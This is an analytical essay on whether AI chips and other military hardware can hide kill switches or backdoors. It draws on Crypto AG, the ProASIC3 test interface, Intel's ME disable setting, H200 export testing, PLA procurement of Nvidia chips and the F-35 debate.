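Crypto also differed from Nvidia in ways that made its secret easier to keep. Intelligence agencies owned it outright, and in the 1970s it had only about 250 employees. Even so, its engineers kept noticing that something was wrong. Two of them found they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. A similar weakness in Nvidia's chips would have to go unnoticed by far more engineers, although very few people might need to know about a small function that did nothing until someone triggered it.

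### An access route in a military chip

Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. According to eeNews Europe, the American company Actel launched the ProASIC3 in 2005. Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, advertised it as highly secure. The researchers found references to its use in weapons, guidance and flight control.

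Actel said that nobody could read back the design a customer had loaded into the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods found undocumented commands, protected by a 128-bit key, that could read it back. Anyone with the key could also reprogram the chip or permanently damage it. No update could remove this means of access, because it was in the silicon.

The researchers first learned the chip's normal commands from files that Actel's design software produced. They then sent other commands through the port that factories use for testing, and measured the chip's power use as it responded. One command required a key that no manual mentioned. They estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years to recover the key, but their more sensitive sensor took about a day. The scan took two weeks. An early draft leaked in May 2012, making their findings public seven years after the chip's launch.

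Microsemi replied that no designed feature could bypass the customer's security. It said that it disabled the chip's internal factory-test facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter the facility without the customer's passcode. Laoyaoba's *Microsemi denies FPGAs have backdoor security flaw* reports that the company could not confirm or deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details. SecurityWeek wondered what type of device the researchers had tested, since Microsemi said that shipped chips were protected. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that the access route was its factory test interface. He also rejected press reports that China had planted it, which the researchers had never claimed.

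The access route existed, but the two sides disagreed about whether customers were protected from it. The researchers called it a deliberate backdoor because they had found traces of it in Actel's design software. Those traces show that someone designed the feature on purpose, but people also design factory test interfaces on purpose. Engineers who find a circuit can't tell from it why the designer included it. An attacker would also have to reach the test port. The researchers warned that this might be possible over a network in some systems, but did not demonstrate it.

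### The off switch in Intel's Management Engine

The Management Engine is a small computer inside the chipset of an Intel machine. It helps start the main processor and has access to almost all the data passing through the machine. It also supports Intel's remote-management technology, in which researchers had found a critical flaw earlier in 2017. Intel had built the engine into its boards since 2006, according to Security Affairs, and owners had no official way to turn it off.

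In August 2017 three researchers at the security company Positive Technologies announced that they had found an undocumented way to disable Intel's Management Engine. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes how they worked out how to unpack the engine's compressed firmware and searched configuration tools that Intel supplied to motherboard makers but not to the public. In one file they found a field called "reserve_hap", with a comment that mentioned a "High Assurance Platform". A web search linked the name to an NSA programme for trusted computers. When they changed the setting, the engine stopped responding to commands. The firmware showed that the engine still prepared the machine to start, but then waited in a loop instead of launching its main programs.

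Intel confirmed the connection. It said it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the US government programme, and that it did not officially support the setting. Positive Technologies does not say how long the setting had existed, but the chipsets that introduced this version of the engine went on sale in 2015, so the setting had probably gone unnoticed in them for about two years.

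Intel's setting let the owner turn off the maker's remote-management feature, which made it almost the opposite of the kill switch that Chinese officials feared in the H20. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) observed that the NSA might well want to disable a part that posed a security risk. The American government was better placed than almost any other buyer to ask for assurances from Intel, an American company under American law, but its programme still obtained a way to shut down most of the Management Engine. Other governments bought the same chips without learning about the setting.

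An off switch is also easier to check than a supplier's promise. The researchers could watch the engine stop responding, and they found no instruction in the firmware that would let it leave the loop. But the check was incomplete, and several basic parts of the firmware keep running. A flaw in any of them would still be dangerous. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a mailing list for firmware developers, Pearson (2017) objected that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled". The researchers also could not find out what the setting changed in Boot Guard, Intel's protection for the start-up process.

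A foreign military could ask Nvidia for a similar setting that turned off every function the military did not need. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to agree, but the US government would have a reason to object if the setting also turned off location checks, because smugglers would use it too. The military would also have to trust that the setting turned off everything it was supposed to.

Employees and leaked documents revealed Crypto's secret, and the research teams behind the other two discoveries got their first clues from the makers' own software. None of the three discoveries came from inspecting silicon alone. It is therefore sensible to look for evidence of a hidden function in an AI chip by examining Nvidia's drivers and tools and talking to its former employees.

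### Reviews, signatures and open designs

The most direct way for a supplier to reassure a buyer is to let the buyer's engineers read the circuit plans and firmware source code in a supervised room, without taking copies. The Swiss inquiry gives some evidence that such access works. GPDel concluded that Swiss agencies had avoided weakened Crypto machines, and that being able to check the equipment and influence its design had been important. But it thought this was possible only with suppliers that developed and made their products in Switzerland, and that the government had almost no influence over whether a foreign supplier was trustworthy.

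Even a domestic supplier can deceive its government. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary, states that a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. The government discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008 and fixed it.

A Chinese military reviewer of Nvidia's design would have to assume that the factory had used the same plans the reviewer was shown. The reviewer could test this by taking apart a random sample of delivered chips, but would then need to compare billions of transistors with the plans. The review would also reveal Nvidia's most valuable secrets to a rival's armed forces, so neither the company nor the US government is likely to allow it.

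A supplier could more easily offer buyers control over firmware. Freezing the firmware keeps out harmful updates, but doesn't remove anything already hidden. With buyer signing, the chip would run new firmware only if both Nvidia and the buyer had signed it, so a government could not disable the chip simply by ordering Nvidia to write an update. The buyer could still install security fixes after testing them. But unless Nvidia also supplied the source code, the buyer could not properly read the software it was signing. Nvidia also designs the circuit that checks the signatures, so the buyer would have to trust that the chip did not secretly accept a third key.

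Several parties could share control instead. Suppose that five organisations in different countries each hold a key, and the chip accepts firmware with any three signatures. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of giving in to pressure or losing its key to a thief, the chance that at least three fail is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. The result holds only if the keyholders are independent. The US government split the Clipper chip's keys between two of its own agencies. Buyers might also distrust a Swiss keyholder, because the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. A hostile military would probably insist that its own signature be required, and would still have to trust Nvidia's signature-checking circuit.

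Open designs let anyone look for a hidden function, including researchers with no connection to either government. They do not show what the factory made. A country could manufacture an open design in its own factories, but China's cannot match the most advanced foreign ones. A buyer could also load an open design into an FPGA, so that the manufacturer would not know what the chip would do. However, the FPGA would be far slower than a dedicated AI chip, and the buyer would have to trust that it had no undocumented access route like the one in the ProASIC3.

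### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The 2025 proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combine several of these ideas. They would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI accelerator to monitor it. This processor could confirm that the owner was keeping to an agreement, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing the owner's data. It could also block work that broke the agreement. Its design would be open to inspection, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would stop the owner from interfering with it.

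This could help two rivals that have agreed to limits and each want proof that the other is complying. It is less suited to a military that only wants to know whether a foreign chip will work in a war. The guarantee processor can stop the accelerator, so it is a disclosed kill switch, and whoever can change its rules controls the chip. Requiring the buyer's signature for rule changes would prevent unwanted ones, but the buyer would still have to accept the rules in force when it bought the chip.

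The enclosure has to resist an owner with a well-equipped laboratory, or the owner could cheat. But the same protection would hinder a suspicious military that wanted to use such a laboratory to open the chip and look for hidden functions. The military could take apart a random sample and accept the loss, but it would have to assume that the unopened chips were the same. The accelerator could also contain a hidden function of its own, even if the guarantee processor beside it worked exactly as claimed.

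### Whose doubts the H200 tests answer

The Commerce Department opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a seller can get the more lenient licensing policy only if an independent laboratory reviews every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a representative sample of each batch.

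The tests are mainly meant to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The rule lists processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips. It also refers generally to "technical capabilities and functions", but does not mention searching for backdoors or remote-disable functions. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", which is broader than anything the rule spells out.

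The tests therefore answer Washington's doubts about how much computing power it is selling. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that sending them through an American laboratory also let the United States charge a 25% tariff.

Sampling works well for measuring speed, because chips of the same model should perform alike, but it is much less useful for detecting tampering with selected chips. If someone altered 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 and the laboratory tested 100 at random, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including an altered chip.

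The rule sends every H200 through the United States on its way to China, which could make the chips harder for Chinese buyers to trust, because American agents had already hidden trackers in some shipments of servers. Doubts in China predated the rule. In December 2025, *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025) reported that industry experts expected persistent cybersecurity concerns to hold down demand for the chip.

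A test meant to answer Beijing's doubts would start after delivery, and the buyer would choose the laboratory and which chips to test. The American export rule does not prevent such a test, but it requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for a military user, so China's armed forces could not openly buy H200s under the rule.

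## How military buyers have acted on the suspicion

American rules bar China's armed forces from buying advanced Nvidia chips, but Chinese military units have kept requesting them in public tenders, which invite suppliers to bid. These tenders are a good test of Jensen Huang's remark that neither military would rely on the other country's technology. A tender shows what a unit wanted and an award notice shows who agreed to supply it, but neither proves that the chips arrived.

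### Tenders that name Nvidia chips

The largest study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the business-data company WireScreen, describes more than 3,800 procurement records of the Chinese government and military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records name a specific accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. The A800 appears in 70 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made these two chips for China to comply with earlier American limits.

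The buyers came from nearly every branch of the Chinese military. They included units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four A100 servers and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, reports hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. In July 2025, the month of the Chinese regulator's summons, a buyer issued a tender for a server with H20s to run simulations.

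The procurement records document suppliers agreeing to deliver American technology to the Chinese military, but some purchases fell through. The records therefore don't fully support the claim of WireScreen's analyst, John Costello, who told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist several failed tenders in another form. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that Sitonholy, then an Nvidia partner, won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a cyber unit in Guangdong, but the records do not show whether it delivered them. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA.

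An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". That figure almost certainly understates the PLA's demand. The largest single contract WireScreen identified, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers for the National University of Defense Technology. If only one in five of those servers held a single Nvidia chip, the cluster would contain about 95. But Nvidia is right that the requests are small by industry standards. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has requested.

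A unit can also buy a chip it distrusts. Most of the known uses are simulation, password cracking and other data-centre work, which staff can run behind an air gap. A shutdown there would usually delay the work by weeks rather than lose a battle. The Times raises the possibility that some military buyers wanted to take the chips apart and look for weaknesses, which would be consistent with suspicion. The armed forces presumably don't advertise their most secret purchases, so the tenders are weak evidence of what they would accept in nuclear command.

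WireScreen found that units often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, two approved Chinese brands, which made the purchase look domestic on paper. A Chinese server could also improve security if its management controller came from a supplier the military trusted, but it would not protect against a function hidden in the GPU. The units that wrote these tenders either were not very worried about such a function or thought they could accept the risk.

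### Have the orders moved to Huawei?

In 2022 CSET identified 97 individual AI chips in public PLA purchase records, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. It found no orders from military units or state-owned defence companies for high-end Chinese AI chips.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) examined contracts for military tools built on DeepSeek's AI models. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose computing hardware mainly uses Huawei processors, including its Ascend AI chips. The company appears to earn a large share of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this.

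The two studies sampled different records, so they don't measure a trend precisely, but the change from no orders to large contracts is too big to dismiss. These contracts did not replace the demand for American chips. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the PLA as buying Nvidia chips while running a growing share of Huawei processors.

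It is much harder to say whether the July 2025 accusation caused any of this. WireScreen's totals each cover all of 2019 to 2025, and Cheung analysed tenders from about six months of 2025, some of which predate the summons. A fair test would count Nvidia and Huawei requests of similar size in the year before and the year after July 2025, and would separate tenders that failed for lack of supply from those that units withdrew. These studies do not make that comparison, so they cannot show that requests for Nvidia chips fell because of the accusation.

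Institutions close to the military kept buying Nvidia chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with strong defence ties, but it is not a PLA unit, and it bought the chips for its management school.

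The university's cybersecurity school rented chips instead of buying them. In January 2026 it awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to servers with eight H200s, for about 441,000 yuan apiece. That is roughly 55,000 yuan per chip, or an eighth of what the management school paid to own one. Renting is cheaper for a short project, and American officials have no shipment to intercept. It also limits the customer's loss if the chips stop working.

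Universities as a whole hardly reacted to the accusation. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found purchases of restricted American-designed hardware in government records from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists buyers in six cities, including Beijing and Kunming. One order for a Peking University hospital combined Nvidia networking equipment with a Huawei server. C4ADS (2026) cautions in its full report that it counted only chips named in the available documents, so the true number is probably higher.

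Patent applications and a company's advertising suggest that the Chinese military might train AI systems on American chips and use Chinese chips in the field. In roughly two years of patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons, Reuters found 35 that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. A PLA Rocket Force university filed a patent in June 2025 for a target-detection system that it had trained on A100s. Landship, which fits AI systems to military vehicles, advertised a system built on Huawei chips that identifies targets in satellite images. This division would make sense for an army that feared a remote shutdown, but also for one that expected the American supply to stop, and a few patents and a sales brochure are not enough to establish which motive applied. Most of the two years also came before the summons, and Reuters could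 not tell whether the researchers were using old stock.

The simplest explanation for the continuing demand is that American chips perform better. In November 2026 a congressional commission on China found that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trailed the best American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Nvidia replies that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Both could be right, since an army with enough adequate chips can still want better ones for its hardest calculations.

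### Beijing's instructions to companies and state bodies

China's civilian buyers also wanted Nvidia chips, but in August 2025 officials discouraged them from buying the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies received orders to stop buying after Washington lifted its own ban. In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter rule for state-funded data centres. New projects had to use domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

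That rule applied to every foreign AI chip, not only the model the regulator had questioned. Beijing had also begun steering government offices away from Intel and AMD processors in late 2023, well before anyone in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) links the push for domestic chips to repeated American export controls. Chinese makers took nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025. AMD had about 4%, which leaves Nvidia with some 55%.

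The policy became harder to follow in January 2026. *Confusion mounts as China issues vague rules on Nvidia H200 imports* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that on 13 January Chinese officials told some technology companies to buy the H200 only in special circumstances, such as university research. Officials then approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* (Reuters). They had not yet settled the conditions of the approvals, but one source said these were so restrictive that the companies were not placing orders.

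The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20, so a government that suspected a hidden shutdown function in one had good reason to suspect it in the other. But officials would hardly have let three of the country's largest technology companies install 400,000 H200s if they were convinced the function existed. They may have thought the risk was small, or that it was acceptable for video apps and chatbots but not for the armed forces.

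The approvals led to little trade. Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reported that none of the chips had shipped. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Chinese commentary supports his point about dependence. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate, reports that writers who opposed buying the H200 pointed to April 2025, when Washington stopped H20 sales without warning.

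By November 2026 Nvidia was saying that American export controls had effectively shut it out of China's AI data centres. AsiaOne's article also cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. The same month, Washington banned Chinese customers from renting large quantities of chips they may not buy, as McGuire explains. If officials enforce that rule, renting will be much less useful to military-linked customers.

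Fear of another sales ban explains more of Beijing's civilian policy than fear of a kill switch does. It accounts for the restrictions on all foreign chips, and sales had been banned before. Industrial policy explains much of the rest. Suspicion of hidden controls best fits the stricter policy on national security work, but even that link is uncertain, because government bodies are also the customers Beijing can most easily order to buy Chinese chips.

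### The F-35 scare

American allies had their own argument about a kill switch a few months before the H20 dispute. In early March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. European politicians began to ask what else Washington could withhold, and attention turned to the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many European air forces fly or have ordered. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch in the aircraft was more than a rumour. He offered no technical evidence, and added that the aircraft would be easier to ground through its mission-data system.

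The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that any kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside. These denials have the same limits as Nvidia's, because a foreign air force cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software. The Belgian and Swiss officials had their own interest in being right, but they had also chosen the aircraft and would have been embarrassed to find a switch.

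Everyone involved accepts that the F-35 depends on American support. It needs three things in particular:

- Mission data files, which hold the radar signatures and other information that the aircraft uses to recognise threats. American and allied staff prepare many of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.
- An American-run computer network, which handles maintenance records and orders for parts.
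- Spare parts from a shared international pool that the programme office manages.

Washington could make the jets less effective without any hidden function by withdrawing this support. They could still take off the next morning, but over the following months they would become less able to recognise new threats, and more of them would stay on the ground for lack of parts.

Several governments reconsidered buying the F-35, but their stated reasons went beyond fear of a kill switch. In March 2025, Portugal's defence minister spoke about the predictability of allies and possible limits on maintenance and components. Canada ordered a review of its planned purchase of 88 jets amid a trade dispute and threats to its sovereignty, and its defence minister mentioned the chance to assemble a rival aircraft in Canada. Spain ruled out the F-35 that August, when it wanted to spend most of its new defence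 money in Europe.

Other countries bought more F-35s. Britain announced an order for 12 in June 2025, and Denmark announced 16 more that October. Denmark did so even though the American president wanted to take over Greenland, a Danish territory, and the chairman of its parliament's defence committee had said in March that he regretted supporting the original purchase. The order does not prove that Denmark trusted Washington, because Denmark already had the pilots, hangars and training for the F-35, and no European company sold a comparable stealth fighter.

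A fighter wears out parts on every flight, whereas a data-centre GPU can run for years on its original firmware and seldom needs replacing. Withholding support would therefore weaken an ally's AI chips much more slowly than its aircraft. An American government that wanted quick leverage over chips would have to stop new sales, which hurts only buyers who need more, or build in a remote-disable function.

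Some allied military buyers have dealt with the risk by isolating American technology from its supplier. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company and a NATO agency each chose a version of Google's cloud that runs on the customer's own site with no connection to Google. These contracts show that a buyer can want American technology and still refuse to depend on a connection to the supplier. They cover whole computing systems, so they don't show whether either buyer trusts a particular AI chip.

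### American limits on Chinese chips

The United States treats Chinese chips much as China treats American ones. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 will forbid federal agencies to buy electronics containing chips from the Chinese processor maker SMIC or the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban will cover Huawei's Ascend chips because SMIC makes them. An earlier law already keeps Huawei's telecoms equipment out of government systems.

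The law applies whether or not anyone has found a backdoor. Officials can add a company if they determine that a government such as China's owns it, controls it or is otherwise connected to it. The provision's Senate sponsors, Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn, pointed to the three companies' ties to the Chinese state and military.

Congress also weighed the risk against cost. It gave contractors five years to comply, until 2027, after they objected that they could not easily trace every chip in their products. Agencies do not have to remove chips from equipment they already own, and agency heads can waive the ban for some purchases. The long delay suggests that legislators did not expect an imminent shutdown. They were more likely worried about growing dependence on subsidised Chinese suppliers, with hidden functions as one of several possible consequences.

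India accepted higher costs sooner than China did. In 2023 it barred makers of military drones from using Chinese components, over fears that the parts could leak intelligence. In February 2025 its defence ministry cancelled contracts for 400 army drones that contained Chinese components. India had a more immediate reason for suspicion than most buyers of AI chips have, because Chinese and Indian troops had killed each other on their disputed border in 2020. The drone decisions also show security outweighing price more clearly than Beijing's chip guidance does, because the ministry gave up equipment it had already ordered.

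### Would location checks drive buyers away?

The American technology associations expect compulsory location checks to drive away foreign customers, while supporters of the checks expect faster licences and more sales. The evidence so far favours the supporters in the short run, mainly because most buyers have no alternative supplier.

A large foreign buyer that turned down American AI chips would struggle to replace them. In June 2026 David Feith, who was arguing for tighter export controls, gave Congress estimates from the Institute for Progress of how much AI computing capacity Huawei and the United States would produce that year. Huawei's output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total of 6.89 million, and Chinese customers want most of it. Huawei makes far more chips than that, but each is much weaker than a B300.

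Gulf buyers have already accepted American conditions on chip purchases. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies are state-backed, though neither is a defence ministry. Their acceptance shows that governments with money and other suppliers will put up with American oversight to get the best chips. The deals are only partial evidence that buyers would accept ping-based checks, because reporting to Washington is less intrusive than a function inside the chip.

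Opponents of a location requirement can argue that it might provoke a stronger reaction from China, whose regulator cited the tracking proposals in a summons before any of them had become law. But Beijing was pushing for domestic chips before the proposals, and the April 2025 sales ban had given it a stronger reason to do so. American controls also keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so a location requirement would put fewer sales at risk there than in an open market.

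Whether total sales rise or fall depends on how much location checks raise the approval rate and how many orders they drive away, and nobody yet knows either number. For example, if Washington approves 60% of the orders from a high-risk country and the checks would raise this to 75%, sales fall only if the checks drive away more than 20% of the orders, because 80% × 75% = 60%. If the checks don't raise the approval rate, every lost customer is a net loss. The Chip Security Act contains no promise of faster approvals, so the supporters' forecast depends on what the Commerce Department does afterwards.

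Military buyers differ too much for a single forecast. The likely effects in this table are inferences from their access to other suppliers.

| Buyer | Access to American AI chips | Main alternative | Likely effect of compulsory location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's armed forces | None legally | Huawei and other domestic chips | No lawful sales to lose; smuggled chips become riskier to connect to a network |
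| Close American allies | Generally good | Few at similar performance | Small, if company statements or audits are enough |
| India's armed forces | Good, though American policy has shifted | Domestic chips that are still in development; Chinese ones are politically unacceptable | Some delay, and more money for domestic designs |
| Militaries friendly with both Washington and Beijing | Depends on licences | Huawei, where it has chips to spare | The most likely to switch, especially for secret sites |

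The associations' warning is more persuasive over a longer period. Huawei said in May 2026 that a breakthrough would let it make cutting-edge chips within five years, according to The New York Times. A military choosing a supplier for the 2030s might accept slower chips from Huawei if Washington had by then moved from location checks to licences that expire. But it would also have to consider whether Beijing could order Huawei to build in the same control.

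The first direct evidence should come from Nvidia's customers, since neoclouds outside the United States will soon have to use Fleet Intelligence. If they keep ordering at the same rate in 2027, the prediction that location checks will drive buyers away will look weak, at least for commercial companies. Their orders will be less useful as evidence about armed forces, which have more to keep secret and can often pay extra for secrecy.
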